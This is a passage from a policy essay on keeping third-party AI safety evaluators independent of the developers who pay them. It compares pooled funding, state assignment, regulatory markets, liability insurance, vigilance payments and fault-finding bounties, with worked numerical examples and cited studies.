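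Duflo and colleagues note that concentration may help, because a well-known auditor in a small market could have more reputation to lose. But they add that recent American experience shows this is not enough without regulatory oversight. Somebody must also act on the reports, since the plants in Gujarat that cut their pollution were the ones the regulator was likely to punish.

### The Forum's letter and the AEF-1 standard

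The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 addresses how evaluators are paid more than how they are chosen. The signatories oppose pay that depends on findings. They also want developers not to sue evaluators in retaliation, and they want funding arrangements that would continue after an unflattering report. These conditions would rule out the deal that McGuire described. But a developer could still pay an evaluator a flat fee and, after a harsh report, never invite it back. The letter does not mention this case, though its general language about retaliation might cover it.

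The signatories also want each developer to embed several evaluators. This could encourage or prevent shopping, depending on which results are published. If a developer can publish only the best of five results, the dangerous model in the example has a 58% chance of passing, but if all five are published, their average has a 1% chance of being a pass. The signatories ask for the version that prevents shopping, in which evaluators publish their findings and how their conclusions differ, after a time-limited process for removing a few kinds of sensitive material. Evaluators could also speak directly to the developer's board. However, the developer would still choose all the evaluators and might choose five that it expected to agree with it.

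The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's set of standard terms, as one way to implement such conditions. Early adopters include METR, Transluce and SecureBio. An evaluator that has adopted the standard can reject poor terms without seeming unreasonable. But all three are evaluators, and a developer that dislikes the standard can look for an evaluator that hasn't adopted it. Partial adoption could therefore lead the developers with the most to hide to choose the evaluators with the weakest terms.

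A single evaluator also has difficulty refusing weak terms. Apollo, for example, accepted terms from OpenAI that fell short of its own standards. AEF-1 would be much stronger if legislators or an accreditor made it a condition of approval, because no approved evaluator could then offer a developer easier terms.

### Pooled funding

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists fears that AI audits will repeat the mistakes of bond ratings. She wants companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

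A pool would stop an evaluator from depending on a single client's fees, but developers could still shop for lenient evaluators unless somebody else made the choice. Duflo and colleagues make this point about Gujarat, where even if auditors had received fixed payments from a central fund, plants would still have had a reason to look for favourable ones. If the pool paid whichever evaluator a developer picked, lenient evaluators would still get more work.

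The contributors could also put pressure on the pool as a whole. If five developers funded it equally and one left after a harsh report, the pool would lose a fifth of its income. If contributions depended on revenue, the largest developer might supply half the money and have much more influence. A legal duty to contribute, or a commitment several years in advance, would reduce this danger. The pool's managers should also be independent of its contributors.

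Pooled funding would probably help new evaluators most, because a small organisation that relies on two or three clients cannot easily afford to lose one. If the pool supported more such evaluators, a lottery could select from a larger group.

### State assignment and the surcharge in California

Neither the Forum's letter nor pooled funding would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. State assignment would, but according to CalMatters, California's November report only recommends that the state consider it.

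Other recommendations would make assignment more useful. According to UA.News, the report proposes that licensed evaluators have enough access to assess models continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings, so developers could no longer control what regulators learned by redacting published findings. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, which would give an assigned evaluator time to learn how their systems work.

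State officials might choose badly too. California benefits from its AI companies' taxes and jobs, and a governor might prefer evaluators who share his politics. A lottery under published rules would leave less room for favouritism than case-by-case decisions. The state would still need staff who could tell which evaluators were competent enough to enter the lottery. A federal law might also prevent California from requiring the audits.

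Assignment does not seem to be an immediate political priority. Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, promised to act quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and the power to shut down models, but he did not mention assignment in his statement as CalMatters quotes it. Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December.

The report also suggests a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project intended to widen access to AI, so the surcharge would not be a form of central payment and would not make evaluators any more independent.

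A surcharge could even slightly strengthen the incentive to choose a superficial audit. At a hypothetical 10% rate, a developer would owe $200,000 on a thorough audit costing $2 million and $50,000 on a superficial one costing $500,000. Choosing the superficial audit would then save $1.65 million instead of $1.5 million. A developer whose evaluator took no fee would owe nothing. California could avoid both problems by charging developers of similar size the same levy whichever evaluator they had, and it could use the money to pay evaluators. If evaluators were also assigned to developers, the system would closely resemble Gujarat's.

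A cheaper first step would be to require auditors to register each engagement before it begins. The state could then spot a developer that hired several auditors and publicised only one. AB 1405 already requires registered auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq, so a back-checker could return to the files years later, when it might be clearer what the auditor had missed.

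### Soft pressure and a critical review

Rif Saurous's remark about "soft pressure" is one sign that evaluators worry about access. Another comes from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, who told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand and supports her case for regulation. Evaluators might also gain from such remarks if legislators responded by guaranteeing them access. But the remarks are more credible because they cast doubt on the evaluators' own reports. They don't show how often the pressure has changed a finding.

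METR has publicly criticised Anthropic despite depending on it for access. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and found that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its conclusion.

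Many of METR's objections concerned an internal survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR said the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR added that the overall argument missed the possibility that a model could dangerously speed up AI research before fully automating it. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

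The review shows that an evaluator can embarrass a developer without losing access, since Anthropic later gave METR employee-level access. But it was a fairly easy test of METR's independence. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, and the model was already on the market, so the criticism did not threaten a release. A finding that an unreleased model was too dangerous to launch would harm a developer much more.

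METR's donors also protect it unusually well, and it is well known enough that a developer would look bad for dropping it. A new evaluator with one client has neither advantage. Anthropic may tolerate criticism better than other developers, so its response to METR is a poor guide to how others would respond.

METR set a good example by publishing its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. It explained the differences in an appendix and recommended that readers use the original. An oversight scheme could require every evaluator to file its first draft with a regulator before the developer sees it. The regulator could then check whether reports became milder after developers commented.

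Filing drafts would not catch an evaluator that softened its first draft to protect its access. The Gujarat researchers could detect this kind of bias because the same auditors worked under both systems and back-checkers measured the same plants. California could try something similar by assigning the evaluator for a random subset of evaluations and letting developers choose for the rest. If back-checks showed that the same evaluators missed or played down more faults when developers had chosen them, that would be strong evidence that the pressure affected their findings.

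## Using competition among evaluators

Assigning evaluators to developers frees them from pleasing a client, but it also removes a common reward for good work, the chance to win more work. Some reformers would rather let developers keep choosing their evaluators and use competition to raise standards. Whether this can work depends on what the evaluators compete for.

Evaluators that compete for clients try to be cheaper, quicker or easier to deal with than their rivals. A developer that wants an easy pass will count leniency in an evaluator's favor. Evaluators can instead compete to find faults that their rivals missed, with someone other than the developer rewarding them for it.

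### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

In a regulatory market, the state sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private regulators compete for the job of securing them. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe how this would work for AI. Hadfield advised California on its licensing proposals, and Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. The scheme has five steps:

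1. The government chooses an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company covered by the scheme must hire one of them, but can compare prices and switch.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and can fine them for violations.
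5. The government audits the results and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a private regulator that falls short.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to the danger that AI models will help people make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which developers had to hire a licensed red-teaming company to attack their models' safeguards and find weaknesses. A group of experts would license only companies whose testing justified high confidence that a model would not give terrorists such help. The experts would decide what counted as "high confidence" and reassess the companies regularly, perhaps often at first.

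Hadfield and Clark's scheme is mainly meant to attract private money and talent into inventing better ways to oversee AI. They doubt that governments can do this themselves, and they object that developers' own safety research serves goals set by corporate managers. Under the scheme, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any that failed to secure the required outcome would lose its licence.

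This safeguard works only if the government can measure the outcome. It can count car accidents, but several years without a biological attack could happen under either good or bad oversight. The experts would therefore have to judge a red-teaming company by its methods, and the company could save money on any part of the work that they could not easily check.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular type of AI. If ten frontier developers were shared equally among five private regulators, each regulator would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. Hadfield and Clark hope that licences in many countries would create a larger market. That would help with facial recognition, which many companies sell, but much less with frontier AI, because the same few developers operate in most countries.

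### Fathom's version and the power to punish

Fathom, which Freedman runs, has turned similar ideas into a proposal for IVOs. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would set the outcomes, licensed IVOs would compete to verify that AI systems met them, and developers could opt in. Those that did would gain a mark of trust and a clearer legal position. For example, Hadfield and Freedman write in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that a bill in Ohio would make courts presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise.

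Fathom now makes an exception for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It thinks these are too serious for participation to be optional.

| | Hadfield and Clark | Fathom |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary, except for catastrophic risks |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The company | The developer |
| What the evaluator can do about a violation | Fine the company or impose requirements | Refuse to verify the system |
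| What the government can do to a lax evaluator | Suspend, restrict or revoke its licence | Revoke its licence |

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl criticises the lack of fines in Fathom's proposal, pointing out that the only serious penalty an IVO can impose would cut off its own income. Under the June draft of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have reported violations to the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could have gone to court. This was a partial solution, because the attorneys general don't depend on developers' fees but the IVO making the report does.

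The power to fine becomes less useful the more easily a company can respond by moving to a more forgiving private regulator. But Hadfield and Clark want switching to be easy because competition depends on it. A government could reduce this problem by forbidding companies to switch while they have an unresolved violation. It should also collect the fines itself, since a private regulator that kept them would have a reason to invent violations.

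### What a licence has to be worth

If an evaluator can't afford to punish its clients, the threat of losing its licence has to keep it strict. Leniency pays if

extra income > chance of detection × value of the licence

A licence is worth the future profit that the evaluator expects to earn from it. Suppose passing a dangerous model would bring an evaluator $5 million in extra work and its licence is worth $40 million. Leniency becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. If new competitors drive down fees until the licence is worth only $10 million, the chance of detection must exceed 50%. Competition therefore gives evaluators less reason to protect their licences, and in this example the government must detect misconduct four times as often to deter it.

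These figures assume that the government always revokes the licence of an evaluator it catches. If it did so only half the time, the chances of detection would have to double, to 25% and 100%.

Delay weakens the threat further. Scholl says the credit rating agencies could expect to wait a decade or so before facing any penalty for inflated ratings. If an evaluator discounts future losses at 10% a year, losing a $40 million licence in ten years is like losing $15.4 million today. To deter an evaluator that could gain $5 million now, the chance of detection must then exceed 32%. Losing a $10 million licence in ten years would be like losing only $3.9 million today, so even certain detection would not deter that evaluator.

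An evaluator can also lose its licence only once, so the threat of revocation can deter it from one lenient audit but not from many. With a 15% chance of detection and a $40 million licence, one lenient audit earns the evaluator $5 million but costs it $6 million on average. Five lenient audits would earn $25 million but cost only about $22 million on average, because the chance that the government detects at least one is 56%.

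Large enough penalties for each offence would solve this. Scholl cites the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, who paid a fine of just $745,000. Adding a fine of that size to the loss of a $10 million licence would reduce the necessary chance of detection only from 50% to 47%. A $30 million deposit that the evaluator forfeited along with its licence would bring it back to 12.5%. But few small evaluators could afford such a deposit, so the government might have to accept insurance or a donor's guarantee instead.

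### Evidence that rivalry can lower standards

Moody's and S&P, which charge the borrowers they rate, had long dominated the credit rating industry. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as competition from a third agency, Fitch, grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also predicted defaults less well and were less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. If borrowers had simply become safer, ratings would have risen without becoming less accurate.

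The timing alone does not prove that Fitch was the cause. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the question and set out the opposing view that agencies will not inflate ratings because doing so would damage their reputations. The type of competitor may also matter. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of governments' credit ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

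Vehicle emissions tests are a closer match for a compulsory audit, because drivers must have the test but can choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 American garages and other test centres. Those with more competitors passed a larger share of vehicles. They were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, which supports the explanation that they were lenient to keep business.

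Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to corrupt a service when sellers cannot compete freely on price. This matters for proposals to pay AI evaluators a fixed fee. In Gujarat, auditors received a fixed fee, and plants could not choose their auditors. If a government adopted the fixed fee but let developers choose their evaluators, evaluators could not compete on price and would have more reason to attract clients by being lenient.

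In both industries, customers wanted a favorable result and could go elsewhere if they did not get one, so neither case shows that competition always lowers standards. Frontier developers could also go elsewhere under the FRONTIER Act and Fathom's proposal.

### Scholl's objection and the proponents' reply

Scholl expects IVOs to check the minimum that the government demands and otherwise compete on speed and price. He notes that one suggested remedy for credit ratings was to assign the agencies at random. But he argues that assigning IVOs this way would remove the competitive incentive that was supposed to make them invent better tests. On this view, a regulatory market must give up either the IVOs' independence from developers or its own main advantage.

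Hadfield and Freedman emphasise that IVOs would design and run the tests themselves, so a developer could not ask for an easy test. The government could revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proved misleading, if it lost its independence or if its methods became obsolete. Hadfield and Clark add that private regulators would have a reason to expose rivals that cheated, and that a government might have to watch only five or ten of them instead of 1,000 AI companies.

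But a developer that cannot design its own test can still hire the IVO whose test it expects to pass. A rival IVO could expose a lax one only with access to the same models, which it normally would not have. The saving in staff may also disappear in frontier AI, where watching five evaluators could be little easier than watching ten developers.

In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil (2026), a law professor and non-resident fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, takes the objection further. He argues that there would be much less reason to hire IVOs if a public body had the expertise to overrule their technical judgements and the independence to resist powerful companies. This is too strong, because a public body needs fewer people to re-examine a fifth of the evaluators' work than to do all of it. But those people must be at least as skilled as the evaluators,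 which is a serious difficulty for an agency such as the American testing centre.

Even Fathom concedes that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification of catastrophic risks. This is sensible, because regulatory markets are most likely to work for products that many companies sell and that fail often enough for the failures to be counted.

### Insurers as overseers

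Weil instead proposes making developers buy liability insurance and letting the insurers oversee them. An insurer that passed a dangerous developer would have to pay for the harm, whereas an IVO would lose at most its licence. Weil compares this with American car insurers, which pay for accidents and so fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay their claims. Neither task requires expertise in AI. Insurers would hire the same specialists an IVO would, or pay an independent evaluator. Insurers would charge more for systems that were hard to assess and could require repairs as a condition of continued cover. A major change, such as a new training run or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a new assessment.

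Hadfield and Freedman object that insurers cannot price the risk until the law says who is liable for what. Another worry is that there are too few past losses to calculate a premium. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. Legislators could accommodate both arguments by clarifying liability when they make insurance compulsory.

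A developer would still choose its insurer and would probably take the lowest quote. This is a serious problem mainly when losses are rare, because the most optimistic insurer could win clients for years before anything went wrong. If losses were frequent, an insurer that charged too little would soon lose money.

A greater weakness concerns catastrophes. Suppose that each year a developer has a 10% chance of causing $500 million in harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion.

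| | Average harm per year | Average cost per year to an insurer with $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | $50 million | $50 million |
| Catastrophe | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Total | $1.05 billion | $60 million |

The insurer would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, so its premium would reflect less than 6% of the average harm. A precaution that cost $20 million and halved the chance of catastrophe would prevent $500 million of harm a year on average but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

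Weil accepts that insurance cannot deal with the largest risks alone. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of whatever premiums do not cover. He also suggests three ways to extend liability:

- every frontier developer would pay a share of the damage if any one of them caused a catastrophe, as operators of American nuclear reactors do;
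- the government would cover some losses beyond what insurers could pay, as it does for terrorism;
- courts would award extra damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that the developer had risked.

If developers shared the cost of a catastrophe, each would have a reason to want its rivals examined, but a large enough catastrophe would exceed their combined assets. Government cover would compensate victims, but it would make developers more careful only if they paid for it according to their risk. Damages for near misses would put pressure on a developer before a disaster, but would also give it a reason to keep quiet about incidents like those Anthropic found in its old records.

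Weil's best argument is that many precautions reduce both ordinary and catastrophic harm. Better containment of AI agents, for example, might prevent an ordinary break-in and a permanent loss of control. An insurer would pay for it to avoid ordinary claims. The insurer would have less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, because that danger may produce no small claims before a large one.

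### Rewarding evaluators for vigilance

A government could also pay evaluators itself. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to argue that paying evaluators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch would fail. It proposes instead to pay every evaluator unless the government discovers that the evaluator missed unsafe conduct.

In the model, an evaluator first chooses to be thorough or careless. Being thorough costs 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless evaluator catches nobody. Companies see this choice and then decide how to behave. The government's payment is 1.2.

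| How companies behave | Evaluator | Average gain with bounties | Average gain with vigilance payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safely only if the evaluator is thorough | Thorough | −1 | 0.2 |
| Safely only if the evaluator is thorough | Careless | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafely in either case | Thorough | −0.28 | −0.57 |
| Unsafely in either case | Careless | 0 | 0 |

Bounties fail because evaluators earn them only by catching unsafe companies. When a thorough evaluator deters companies from behaving unsafely, it catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent. It then becomes careless, and the companies become unsafe again. With a vigilance payment of 1.2, a thorough evaluator keeps the money when companies behave safely and comes out 0.2 ahead. A careless evaluator lets unsafe companies through and has to return the payment.

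The bottom half of the table shows when vigilance payments are the weaker choice. If companies behaved unsafely whatever the evaluator did, a bounty would have to exceed 1.67 (1 ÷ 0.6) to make thoroughness worthwhile, while a vigilance payment would have to exceed 2.78. The vigilance payment would have to be larger because the evaluator would keep it only if it caught both competing companies, which happens 36% of the time. Bova and colleagues accept that bounties have some short-term appeal where unsafe behaviour is rampant. They also warn that a very large vigilance payment could slow down development that was worth the risk.

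The model leaves out some of the most important problems here. It matches companies with evaluators, so a lenient evaluator gains no extra clients, although the higher cost of being thorough could partly represent lost business. Companies in the model can also see how thorough an evaluator is, while real developers may learn this only after an audit. The government has to discover what evaluators missed, so payments for vigilance depend on back-checks or planted faults.

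Bova and colleagues point out that a reputation system can act as a bounty without anyone intending it. If an accreditor ranked evaluators by the number of faults they found, an evaluator of careful developers would rank below an equally skilled evaluator of careless ones. Ranking evaluators by the share of planted faults they found would be fairer.

### Contests to find faults

Scholl's dilemma arises only if clients are the only thing evaluators can compete for. Evaluators assigned by lottery can still compete to find faults, and how they are paid can affect who enters the contest.

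Suppose that examining a model costs any evaluator $700,000 and that the model has 20 faults. A flat fee of $750,000 would attract both an evaluator that finds 90% of faults and one that finds 60%. If the organisers instead paid $50,000 per confirmed fault, the better evaluator would expect $900,000 and the weaker one $600,000, so only the better one would enter. Paying for results would produce advantageous selection among evaluators if they judged their own ability correctly.

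A careful developer's model might have only four faults. Even the better evaluator would expect to earn only $180,000, so nobody would examine the model. Bova and colleagues identified this weakness of bounties. The organisers could overcome it by secretly planting 16 more faults, so that a thorough evaluator could earn a living however careful the developer was.

Two or more evaluators could examine the same model separately. If each finds 75% of faults independently, two will find about 94% between them and three about 98%. The overlap between their findings also helps to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one evaluator finds 30 faults and another finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second evaluator found 60% of the first one's faults, so its 24 are probably about 60% of all the faults, which puts the total at about 40. Together they found 36, so about four remain.

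Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The calculation gives false reassurance if the evaluators tend to miss the same faults. If 22 faults had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would have been 33, with only about one still hidden, but the overlap might have been due to the evaluators using the same tests. The organisers should therefore choose evaluators with different methods and have them file their findings before they see each other's.

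OpenAI gave its four assessors mostly different tasks, so they do not provide this check. If Transluce overlooks a weakness in OpenAI's tests for deception, METR may not examine those tests at all. Splitting the work lets the assessors examine more, but some overlap is necessary to measure what they miss.

**Paid second audits.** A cheaper option is to pay a second evaluator to re-examine only some audits, with a reward for finding serious faults that the original evaluator missed or played down. The licence calculation gives a rough estimate of how many audits to re-examine. If a second audit exposes a lenient one 75% of the time, re-examining one audit in six gives a 12.5% chance of detection, which is just enough to deter leniency when a licence is worth $40 million. If competition has cut the licence's value to $10 million, the organisers must re-examine two thirds of audits. Limiting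 the number of licences would then be cheaper.

The second evaluator should receive a basic fee as well as a reward, or it will lose interest when most audits are good. As with back-checks, it should not compete with the first evaluator for the same client. A public body should choose the pairs of evaluators and change them regularly to discourage collusion.

**Bounties for errors in published audits.** Anybody could compete for these bounties without access to the developer, including academics and evaluators that had failed to win a contract. They might notice a wrong calculation or a conclusion that did not follow from the evidence. With enough published detail, they could also catch flaws like those METR found in Anthropic's survey. They could not find a fault that appeared only in unpublished training records.

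A central fund should pay these bounties, rather than the evaluator that made the error. Charging the evaluator would encourage care, but it would also encourage short, vague reports with little to check. A central fund would avoid this, especially if an accreditor set the minimum evidence that every published audit had to contain.

### False alarms and duplicated access

Any reward for finding faults also gives evaluators an incentive to report false ones. Bova and colleagues warn that bounties could lead evaluators to fake or exaggerate unsafe conduct, particularly when developers are careful and real faults are scarce. False alarms could delay a safe model and lead developers to ignore genuine warnings.

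Suppose a bounty is worth $100,000, a claim costs $5,000 to prepare, and reviewers mistakenly accept 10% of false claims. A false claim then earns $5,000 on average. If claimants had to pay a $10,000 deposit, which they lost when reviewers rejected the claim, a false claim would lose $4,000 on average. Someone who had found a real fault, and had a 90% chance of having the claim accepted, would still expect to gain $84,000. Reviewers should return the deposit for honest mistakes, since otherwise people might not report faults they were unsure about. The reviewers should be independent of both the developer and the original evaluator, since both would prefer to reject the claim.

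More evaluators also mean more people who could leak or lose a developer's secrets. If each organisation with access had a 2% chance per year of a serious leak, the chance of at least one among five organisations would be almost 10% per year. Developers would also have to answer many of the same questions several times, taking time that safety staff could spend fixing faults.

Much of this duplication is avoidable. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises, use the same secure computers and read a shared set of documents and answers, while keeping their conclusions separate. Only questions about the most serious risks need two full examinations. For the rest, a second evaluator could check a random sample, chosen after the first evaluator has filed its report.
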